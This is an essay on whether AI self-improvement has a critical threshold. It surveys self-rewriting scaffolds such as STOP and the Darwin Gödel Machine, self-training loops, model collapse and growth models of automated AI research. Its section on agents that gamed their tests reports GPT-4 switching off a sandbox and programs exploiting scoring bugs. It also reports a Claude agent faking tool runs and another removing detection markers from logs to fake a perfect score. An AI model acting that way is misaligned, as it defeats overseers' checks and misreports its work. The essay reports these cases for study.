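Alexander raises a deeper problem with the comparison to a reactor, which is that an AI keeps its improvements, whereas the pile loses any neutron that escapes. He imagines Elon Musk with an immortal electronic brain that he can edit. After a year of study, Musk finds a change that makes him slightly more intelligent, then looks for another. He still has the first change however long the second takes to find. In this sense, any mind that can keep improving itself is already "critical", and the important question is whether the next breakthrough takes more or less time than the last.

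Suppose the first breakthrough takes a year. If each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, Musk will have seven after ten years and 25 after about 98 years. If each takes 10% less time, the intervals total less than ten years however many breakthroughs there are, so progress keeps speeding up until it meets some physical limit. There is still a threshold between the two cases, and it is quite sharp, but below it progress slows without dying out. One finds this threshold by timing the improvements, not by counting how many each one causes.

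Christiano made a related objection in 2022, in a comment on the post by Soares and Bensinger. On Yudkowsky's picture, as Christiano describes it, early systems can improve only some parts of their own design and soon run out of things to change. A single innovation then takes *k* above 1, and progress accelerates without human effort. Christiano thinks "*k* > 1" is not a key threshold. Humans and AI systems work on the same research, and in his view this process has a *k* above 1 and increasing returns well before takeoff, starting slowly and getting faster. On this view, the best guide to the speed of takeoff is how fast human-driven research is already improving AI.

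Christiano predicted that by the time AI has doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other kinds of work, and more likely about a trillion. He also disputed Yudkowsky's old suggestion that people program as clumsily as someone without a visual cortex would paint, so an AI with a proper sense for code would soon surpass them. The systems that could write code by 2022 wrote it in much the same style as people and with the same tools.

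If Christiano is right, the moment when AI could carry on alone may not stand out in the record of progress. Alexander explains that the human labour behind each breakthrough will probably shrink gradually, so that removing the last small amount will hardly change the speed. The moment would still matter, because people could no longer halt progress just by stopping work. But a combined *k* above 1 does not show how close that moment is, because the figure includes everything people contribute.

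Soares largely accepted the correction. He replied that he and Yudkowsky had perhaps confused the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds, and he apologised. He still expected sudden jumps, like the one he thinks separated humans from chimpanzees, but he no longer thought self-improvement was likely to be the first such jump in AI systems as large and opaque as today's. He considered it possible that an AI would do drastic things in the world before it learned to improve itself much.

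Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the title's question with "Probably." They still give the reactor and the chimpanzee as examples, and they list AI that builds smarter AI as one possible source of a threshold, along with better long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, or a mixture of abilities that all have to be good enough together. They say that nobody knows where any of these thresholds lies, and that their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on there being one. It requires only that AI keeps getting better, at whatever speed, until it surpasses people. They see the possibility of a threshold mainly as a reason to act early.

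This is easier to defend than the 2008 claim, but it predicts much less. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a model three or four times larger might be enough, since a human brain is larger than a chimpanzee's by roughly that factor. By the figures in their own notes, the largest models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. That growth amounts to five successive fourfold increases, which made the models far more useful but did not set off a takeoff.

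## Language models that rewrite the programs around them

Nobody understands a large language model well enough to redesign it by hand, but the scaffold around it can be a short, readable program. Since 2023 several research groups have had language models rewrite their own scaffolds while the models stay the same. The model proposes a change, such as generating five answers and keeping the best, and most systems then test whether the new scaffold does better. The better scaffold directs the search for the next change.

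These systems work on their own methods, as EURISKO did. The researchers also ran control experiments, which Lenat did not, switching off part of the loop to see how much of the progress that part accounted for.

### STOP and the strength of the model

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, were the first to build such a loop with a language model. The loop starts from a "seed improver", a few lines of Python that they wrote themselves. The seed improver takes a program, a utility function that scores programs, and a language model. It prompts the model for several better versions of the program and returns the one with the highest score.

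The improver is also a program, so it can work on itself. For this it needs a score for improvers, and STOP uses the average score of the programs that an improver produces on a set of tasks. If *I*₀ is the seed improver, *û* this average score and *L* the language model, each round is

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

In the main task, a program had to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings. Each label depended on whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contained an odd or an even number of ones, and some labels were wrong. Guessing got about half of the labels right.

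With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61%, and the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by 3% or more. The average also fell with Mixtral, an open model, though more slowly.

GPT-4's gains carried over to new tasks. One of its better improvers beat the seed improver on all five that the researchers tried. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a set of logic problems, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

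This looks like a capability threshold somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but there are other explanations. GPT-3.5 started higher, at 65%, so it had less room to improve. STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad change can spoil every later round. One GPT-3.5 proposal replaced random pieces of text in a program, which did little harm to short solutions but broke the longer improver. Zelikman and colleagues think a stronger scaffold and a larger budget might overcome some of weaker models' limits. Three models and one main task are also too few to show whether the change from decline to improvement is sharp.

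Later results support the idea that the threshold depends on the scaffold as well as the model. In one 2026 system, described below, a model raised its score from 60% to about 86% when simple automatic checks rejected broken programs. Without the checks, the same model ended at 59%.

The threshold also depends on how much of the work people leave to the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designs its own improvement process as it goes. This approach beat procedures designed by people when the model was strong, but lost to them when the model was medium-strength.

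### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of earlier agents, so a single bad change did much less damage. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving the change will help. The Darwin version relies on tests instead of proofs.

The archive starts with one coding agent, a simple scaffold around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks parent agents from the archive. For each one, another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests a new feature, which the parent adds to a copy of its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

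An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of test tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children its weight falls to 0.1, and a childless agent that solves a fifth of the tasks gets about 0.05. The system therefore favours good agents that it has not yet explored much, but any agent short of a perfect score can still become a parent. At two points on the way to the best agent, a child scored lower than its parent, and a system that kept only the best agent would have abandoned that line.

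The researchers used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, and Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. The table shows the results after 80 rounds, with Polyglot scores from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
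| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, latest agent always the parent | 23% | 14% |

The fourth row matters most for a critical-mass argument because it shows a version in which the agents still improve but the program that improves them doesn't. This version gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. The remaining third or so is the best estimate of what came from agents getting better at making agents. As further evidence of that improvement, 51% of the full system's agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change.

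A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and each of the two main comparisons cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system only on Polyglot, so chance could account for part of the differences in the table. The three Polyglot runs gave similar results.

Selection also inflates the scores. The system chose its best Polyglot agent partly by its score on those 50 tasks, which favors agents that get lucky on them. On the whole benchmark, the same agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. That gain is nearly a third smaller than the gain on the 50 tasks.

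The changes were ones a competent programmer would make. The original editing tool could only show or overwrite a whole file, and the system added commands to view a few lines and replace a single passage. It also had the agent make several attempts at a task and used a model to choose between them. On the same set of SWE-bench tasks, the best agent roughly matched the 51% solved by the leading open-source agent that people had built around the same model.

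### Agents that gamed their tests

EURISKO's heuristic H59 had earned a high rating by adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries. Both of the newer systems produced similar cases.

In STOP, one program reported an accuracy of over 1,000% because it returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, which made the scoring code count matches wrongly. When the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on the number of calls to the model, programs that ignored the limits did better, so the improver selected them. GPT-4 also switched off a safety restriction called a sandbox in 42 of 10,000 proposed improvements, usually with a comment that this was more efficient. A warning in the code did not reduce the number.

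In a more elaborate case, researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop its agents from inventing results. Claude sometimes wrote out a test run and its passing results without running anything. To catch this, the researchers had the program put special markers in its log whenever it actually used a tool. A marker in the model's own text showed that the model had faked the tool use.

One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them. The checker detected faking by looking for copied markers, so it found none, although the problem remained. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with honest changes. The researchers had already hidden the checking code because gaming was more common when agents could see it.

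This matters for measuring a chain of improvements as well as for safety, because a loop that keeps whatever raises the score can appear to produce compounding improvements when it is only getting better at raising the score. Minsky's second requirement was that a program recognise an improvement when it finds one. In these systems, people supplied most of that ability by writing the tests, and they had to protect the tests from the agents.

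### Successors in 2025 and 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parent agents by how well they solve tasks, which is not the same as how well they produce better agents. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by all its descendants. This comes close to estimating a separate multiplication factor for each agent.

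*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this method of choosing parents but gave the agents more evidence. Earlier systems usually showed an agent one failure at a time. The Mendel system can also show an agent failures on several tasks, which helps to separate a lasting weakness from an accident. Alternatively, it can show the record of an agent from another line that attempted the same task. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley version reached 77.9% from the same start with the same number of tests. The Mendel system's gain on SWE-bench was smaller, from 68.3% to 78.3%.

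*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system from November 2026 that uses no task scores while it is improving. In each generation, the model proposes seven changes and makes each one in a separate copy of the current agent. It then reads all the resulting programs, decides which changes are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them. Automatic checks confirm only that the program runs.

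Ren and colleagues also ran the Darwin and Huxley machines from the same starting scaffold with two different models. The table gives the scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 48.3% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 45.6% |

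With either DeepSeek or Qwen, three quite different methods end within five points of one another, while changing the model makes a difference of more than 35 points. With Qwen, none of the methods reaches the score DeepSeek had before any improvement. This is the best evidence in these studies that the model largely determines how far a loop gets, although the Qwen results for the Darwin and Huxley machines come from single runs.

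A smaller experiment, in *Parthenon Law* (2026), fits this less well. Two unrelated models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each built a scaffold for legal work from scratch and finished within 0.4 points of each other. But both are small models, and the test used only ten tasks. Scores also swung by several points between successive versions. The recorded score climbs steadily only because a rule kept the best version so far, so some of the climb may be luck.

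The Darwin and Huxley gains with DeepSeek were also narrow. On SWE-bench Verified, their best agents from the 60 Pro tasks scored 63.3% and 65.3%, compared with 64.0% for the starting scaffold and 73.3% for ELITE's agent. The two older systems had used those 60 tasks to guide their search, so they had probably adapted to them. Whether gains transfer may depend on the details of a run, because the original Darwin machine's changes did carry over from SWE-bench to Polyglot.

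These loops are now very cheap to run. Ten generations of ELITE took about five hours and cost about $8 with DeepSeek. A run of the Darwin machine cost about $45, a five-hundredth of the 2025 cost, though on different tasks and with a cheaper model. If cost had been the main obstacle to runaway self-improvement, there should be some sign of it by now.

### Whether skill at self-editing builds on itself

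For improvements to compound, an agent has to get better at improving agents, and this has to matter more over time. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) tested the first condition. Its agents read records of earlier attempts at self-modification and saw no benchmark tasks during the search. The paper compared a setup in which the starting agent made every change for ten generations with one in which each new agent made the next change.

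Letting the improver evolve added 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and 2.9 points with DeepSeek's. The test had only 120 tasks, so these gains amount to about 2 and 3.5 tasks and could easily be chance.

The changes that the GPT agents made suggest why the effect is small. In the first five generations, they added ways to view parts of files, replace exact text and recover from failures. In the last five, they added a text search but mostly refined tools for reading the records of their own earlier modifications. These refinements should make self-modification easier, but they do little to help an agent fix somebody else's software.

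Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, found a much larger effect. In the original Darwin machine, people wrote the procedure for deciding what an agent should change next. A hyperagent can rewrite this procedure too. The researchers ran hyperagents on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for training a robot. They then moved the hyperagents to a third task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

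To measure skill at improvement alone, the researchers froze the part that makes changes and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The original version gained nothing. The version with experience from the other two tasks raised the score from 0 to 0.63. Transferring only the part that makes changes gave 0.62, and transferring only the part that does the tasks gave 0.10. So the hyperagents had learned something general about improving programs, such as keeping a record of which changes had worked.

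The jump from 0 to 0.63 is a little misleading. The graders started at zero because their answers were in the wrong format, not because the model couldn't do any mathematics, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

In a longer experiment, the researchers let experienced and inexperienced hyperagents modify themselves freely for 200 rounds on the grading task. The experienced ones reached 0.64 and the others 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a compounding process, a large head start should lead to a growing gap, but here the gap had almost vanished by the end. The experienced hyperagents reached a plateau sooner, but it was hardly higher. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

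### Why the loops level off

ELITE's run with DeepSeek followed the usual pattern of a large early gain and smaller later ones. The first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more changes over the next seven generations brought it to 86.7%, with two setbacks along the way. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists "Agent Framework Saturation" as the critical negative result of SICA, an earlier agent that edits all of its own code.

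Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that an agent's gains on a test with a maximum score must eventually shrink, because together they cannot exceed the distance from the starting score to the maximum. An agent that starts at 60% can gain ten points at most four times, however good it is at improving itself.

But the maximum score doesn't explain all of the slowdown. ELITE's first change removed more than half of the failures, and the next four together removed only about a quarter of those that remained. The remaining tasks were probably harder, though.

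The starting scaffolds also had obvious faults, such as an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files. Replacing that tool is a large improvement that can be made only once, so a better starting scaffold might give a different curve. When Ren and colleagues began with an established scaffold and Claude Opus 5.5, the score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted change, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. There was no big initial jump, but the whole rise was seven tasks out of 60, too few to tell whether the score was levelling off.

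The other likely cause is that the model itself doesn't change. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools extend what the hands can do, but rearranging the workshop doesn't make them more dexterous. A scaffold can give a model more attempts, better tools and a record of its mistakes, but the model still has to produce the idea and judge the result at each step. If, after many tries, it can't identify why a program fails, another tool for viewing files is unlikely to help.

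The comparison of DeepSeek and Qwen supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that each fixed model has a ceiling. In 401 programming sessions with AI, they found that the amount of code changed fell steadily from one revision to the next, but programmers showed the same pattern before AI. They have proposed but not run a better experiment, which would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure both the gains and the range of tasks the agent can ever solve.

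If there is a ceiling, it can be far above the starting point. The Mendel machine raised a small model's success rate on the Polyglot tasks from half to more than nine-tenths without changing the model. So an unchanged model can quickly become much more capable in use.

These agents have clearly passed a capability threshold, since they make useful changes to themselves. They have also passed a universality threshold in a weak sense, because they write in Python, which can express any program. They show no sign of having passed the gain threshold. Suppose that ELITE's first change, worth 21.7 points, had caused all the later ones. The total gain of 26.7 points would then imply a multiplication factor of about 0.19. This estimate treats every point as equally valuable, which overstates the early gains, but it also attributes to the first change ideas that the model would have had anyway.

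New models can restart progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of a set of 200 SWE-bench tasks with the simple scaffold that began the Darwin machine's run. It solved 59.5% with the scaffold that the machine had evolved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than the older model had managed. The loop had no part in producing the new model, however. The machine's designers suggest letting a future version rewrite its own training program, so that the model would no longer be fixed.

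## Language models trained on their own output

A fixed model limits how much a system can improve by rewriting its scaffold. A loop that trains the model itself might get past that limit. In the simplest version, a language model answers a set of questions many times, something selects the better answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those. The process then repeats with the new model.

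When a model improves by training on its own output, the gain comes from selecting which answers to train on. If 40% of a model's answers are right and it trains on all of them, it will at best still be right 40% of the time, and usually slightly less often because copying is imperfect. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that, on a numerical task, a model trained on 10 million unselected answers did worse than the model that generated them, despite having 50 times as much training data. When a perfect verifier chose the training data, accuracy nearly doubled.

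### The generation-verification gap

If nobody supplies a check, the model can judge its own answers. This may work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much it helps with the generation-verification gap, the amount by which a model's answers improve when the model's own judgement filters or reweights them. For a simple filter,

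gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers.

They measure the gap before any training, because training can raise a score in other ways, such as by teaching the model the required answer format.

If 40 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, it accepts 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. So 64% of the accepted answers are right. The table compares this judge with two others.

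| The judge passes | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of right, 30% of wrong | 32 | 18 | 64% | 24 points |
| 50% of right, 50% of wrong | 20 | 30 | 40% | 0 |
| 30% of right, 80% of wrong | 12 | 48 | 20% | −20 points |

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same dividing line for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. In this analysis, the outcome depends on the share of right answers that the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. If the difference is above zero, accuracy climbs towards 100%, so even a poor judge is good enough, given time. If it is zero, accuracy drifts, and if it is below zero, accuracy falls towards zero.

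When a language model is trained repeatedly on those of its own answers that a judge accepts, the improvement depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose the model starts at 40% accuracy, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the judge's mistakes are independent from round to round, each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 80/30, and accuracy rises to 64%, 83% and then 93%. If the judge always accepts the same wrong answers, accuracy stays at 64% after the first round, because the model then gives only answers that the judge accepts. A model that judges its own work is probably closer to this second case, since whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to accept that answer.

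### Which models could improve themselves, and at what

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). These were base models, which have been pretrained on a huge amount of text but not trained to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 128 times. It then judged those answers in several ways, for instance by writing out its reasoning and giving a score from 1 to 10.

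On school mathematics problems, the gaps were small. With written-out scoring, the gap for Llama-2 grew from 0.25 points at 7 billion parameters to 0.97 at 13 billion and 3.44 at 70 billion. Qwen-1.5 gained 2.1 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.5 at 72 billion, but the larger model had only half as many mistakes left to remove. Song and colleagues therefore also measured the gap relative to the room left for improvement. For some ways of judging, this relative gap rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining, so each tenfold increase in computing power would add about the same amount. Yudkowsky's example of a fizzle had the same logarithmic shape, although the relative gap measures the improvement available in one round, not the result of many.

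Song and colleagues write that small models cannot improve themselves, and give three examples. Their detailed results clearly support this for only one, the smallest Qwen-1.5 model. Its answers got worse under six of the eight ways of judging them, while the smallest Qwen-2 model improved under seven. In school mathematics, the ability to self-improve seems to disappear gradually as models get smaller.

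The results for sudoku looked much more like a threshold. The puzzles were only four squares by four, but most models still gained nothing from judging their own solutions. Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters solved about 2% of the puzzles or fewer, with or without the filter, while the filter raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 8.8% to 25.8%. The test included no Qwen-2 model between those two sizes, so the change may be less abrupt than it looks. Song and colleagues suggest that the models' training text included examples of people checking mathematics, but not sudoku.

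Size made no difference on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, but its gap was below one point, because checking an answer requires the same fact as giving it. The same model can therefore be well above the threshold in one subject and below it in another.

When the researchers repeated the loop on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for a model with 72 billion parameters as for one with 7 billion. The answers also became less varied, and the models lost some right answers they had previously found only occasionally. Checking answers against the true ones prevented this loss, but using a stronger model as the judge did not, as one would expect if the judge keeps accepting the same mistakes.

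Another experiment had models judge other models' answers. The gap grew with better judges and shrank with better answerers, because the better answerers' mistakes were harder to spot. So for the loop to continue, a model that gets better at answering also has to get better at judging.

### Habits that a model needs before training

A reliable check does not guarantee much improvement. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward based on whether the answer was correct. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same training, Qwen solved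 about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

The researchers traced the difference to four habits: checking intermediate results, abandoning a failing approach, splitting a problem into smaller ones, and working backwards from the target. Qwen had these habits before the training, especially the first two, and Llama mostly lacked them. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what turns up in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

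To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write a small set of examples that showed the habits, then trained Llama on them before repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples that reached wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the habits. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30–35%, so the benefit did not come from writing longer answers. Extra pretraining on mathematical text rich in the habits also brought Llama up to Qwen's level, while similar text without them helped little.

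This is strong evidence for a capability threshold that consists of particular skills. Greater size alone did not provide these skills, since a Llama model more than 20 times larger still rarely abandoned a failing approach. But Llama did not cross the threshold by itself. People identified the skills it lacked, and a stronger model wrote the training examples. Most of the evidence also comes from one number game.

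*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to training with only a few questions, with partly wrong answer labels, or with rewards from the model itself. Qwen models coped well in mathematics and science, which their pretraining had covered, but much less well with graph puzzles. Llama models got full marks on their training questions sooner than Qwen models but improved less on new ones. Their reasoning often did not support their answers, a sign that they were memorising. When Rahman and colleagues first trained a small Llama model on worked reasoning and extra mathematical text, it improved in all three settings where it had previously failed. Training on finished solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

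### Model collapse

Language models get steadily worse if each learns only from the output of the one before and nothing selects among that output, like the machines below von Neumann's threshold, which can build only machines simpler than themselves. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Rare things disappear from the output first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare bird, and a model writes a thousand sentences for its successor to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird, in which case the successor can't learn about it. Over many generations, these losses accumulate and the output narrows towards a few common patterns.

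The researchers trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, used it to generate a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on for nine generations. Later models were worse at predicting real text, and sometimes produced text that the original would never have written. When each generation also saw a random tenth of the original text, the damage was minor. (This version also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real text may not explain the whole difference.)

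In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error rose from round to round when new machine-written stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to a growing collection that still contained the original set. Using a larger set of purely machine-written stories only slowed the rise in error.

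Gerstgrasser and colleagues also explain the difference with a simple mathematical model. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If new data are added to the old, round *n* adds only 1/*n*² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, so the total error stays below about 1.65 times the first round's error, however many rounds there are.

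Keeping real data in the training set limits the error and prevents collapse, but it doesn't ensure that the models improve. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated real and generated data can do worse than one trained on the real data alone. For the models to get better, they still need a way to distinguish good output from bad.

### Loops without an outside check

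*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards that come entirely from the model's own preferences. In majority voting, for example, a model answers a question several times and is rewarded for giving the most common answer. At first, a small Qwen model trained this way did at least as well as one rewarded for matching the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. All five of these rewards in the study led to the same rise and fall, at different speeds. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

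Rewards based on majority voting or a model's own confidence make the model give its most likely answer more often, whether or not it is right. If the right answer makes up 60% of a model's answers to a question, majority voting pushes that share towards 100%. If it makes up 40% and a single wrong answer makes up the rest, the right answer disappears. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence, its most likely answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. The method can make a model more consistent, but it adds little to what the model could already do. It was safer on sets of up to 128 problems, where the training changed the model less.

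A model's own judgement worked better in Countdown, where judging means checking arithmetic. A model that checked whether its own sums reached the target improved from just over 60% to over 80%. He and colleagues count this check as an external reward, even though the same model does the judging, because whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on the model's preferences. Improvement depends on how accurate the check is, and a model can sometimes provide an accurate check itself.

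### Models that write their own problems

A model eventually has little left to learn from a fixed set of questions, so some systems also have the model write new ones. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes one called Absolute Zero, which writes programming problems and runs code to check the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) investigates why systems like this often break down. In its experiments, a model wrote short programs and then predicted what each would print. A filter admitted a program to the training set only if it ran and printed the same thing twice. Before training, the model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly.

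| Filter | What the training rewarded | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| On | Predicting the true output | 71% |
| On | Agreement among the model's own answers | 67% |
| Off | Predicting the true output | below 1% |
| Off | Agreement among the model's own answers | below 1% |

Without the filter, the training set filled up with programs whose output varied from one run to the next. Rewarding the true output didn't help with these programs, because they had no stable answer to learn. The agreement reward worked with the filter on, which seems to conflict with the collapses that He and colleagues saw, but its runs lasted at most 700 steps, so it might have failed later.

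Pu and colleagues then used the agreement reward while letting some of the faulty programs through the filter. Accuracy was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of them, but only 0.4% when it admitted 40%. This is the sharpest threshold in any of these studies, and it applies to the reliability of the check.

This threshold is also stricter than the one in *Rate or Fate?*. By that paper's threshold, accuracy should have kept rising, because a filter that passes all the good programs and 40% of the bad ones is 60 points better than chance. But in a self-feeding loop, bad problems also affect which problems the model writes next, which amplifies the error. An early sign of trouble appeared when only 5% of bad programs got through. The model's agreement with itself was already well above its accuracy in training, although its test score had barely changed.

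Even a strict filter did not produce runaway improvement. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps and more slowly until about step 440, then stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the problems it proposed entered the training set. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a similar plateau in earlier systems, which proposed worse problems as training went on. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a model's questions can look varied while exercising the same few skills.

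### Generality, skills or a reliable check

None of these results points to a threshold of generality. A model with 3 billion parameters could improve greatly at Countdown with the right habits, while one with 72 billion could not improve itself at trivia. Qwen's success in mathematics did not extend to graph puzzles. In each case, it mattered whether the model had the skills for that subject and whether something could tell right answers from wrong ones.

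I think the check is the more fundamental of these two requirements. A model that lacks the skills reaches a plateau, as Llama did, but one with a bad check can get worse the longer it trains. The skills were also fairly easy to supply, since a small set of examples was enough for Llama. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further and argues that verification, not capability, determines the subjects in which models can improve themselves. That is too strong, because Llama had a perfect check in Countdown and still stalled at half of Qwen's score.

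Reliable checks are much easier to find in some subjects than in others. He and colleagues point out that a compiler or a program that checks mathematical proofs works just as well when a model's output becomes more sophisticated. They also attribute much of the recent progress in reasoning to training with checkable rewards. But *Veritas* (2026) notes that most tasks that come from real use have no verifier until someone writes one. Letting models write their own verifiers is risky. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that agents could raise their scores on tests they had written without getting better at the real task.

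A reliable check is therefore closer to a capability threshold than a gain threshold. It makes useful improvement possible, but in these experiments the gains shrank from round to round because the judge had no more mistakes to catch or the model had run out of useful problems. The models were far smaller than the best ones of 2026, so the point where each loop stopped is weak evidence of how far a leading model could get. The gains would compound only if a model got better at judging answers and setting problems fast enough to make up for the easy improvements it had already used.

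## Automated AI research at the laboratories

The self-training loops stopped when they ran out of useful problems or reliable checks, and people then had to supply more. At an AI company, people and AI systems share that work on a much larger scale. Researchers decide what to try, and AI agents write code, run experiments, read papers and generate training data. The company uses the results to train a new model, which helps with the next round. This loop changes the model, the training method and the scaffold, and could eventually change the chips too.

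OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's figures. The article also reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had contributed to insights about pretraining. So the agents make useful improvements to AI, but they still fail on more than half of these tasks without help.

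A loop like this could keep accelerating without people only if two conditions hold. AI has to be able to do all of the research (a capability threshold), and the returns to research have to be high enough for progress to speed up even as ideas get harder to find (a gain threshold). Good assumed that the first guaranteed the second. In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson separate the two and estimate whether the second holds.

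### A growth model with AI researchers

The model tracks software efficiency, *A*, which is the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord derives the growth of *A* in his 2026 paper for Forethought, starting from an equation that Jones published in 1995 to describe how new ideas drive economic growth:

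d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*).

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant measuring how productive that labour is. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 52% faster. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, labour depends on computing power, *C*, and on how efficiently the software uses it, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation gives

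d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*).

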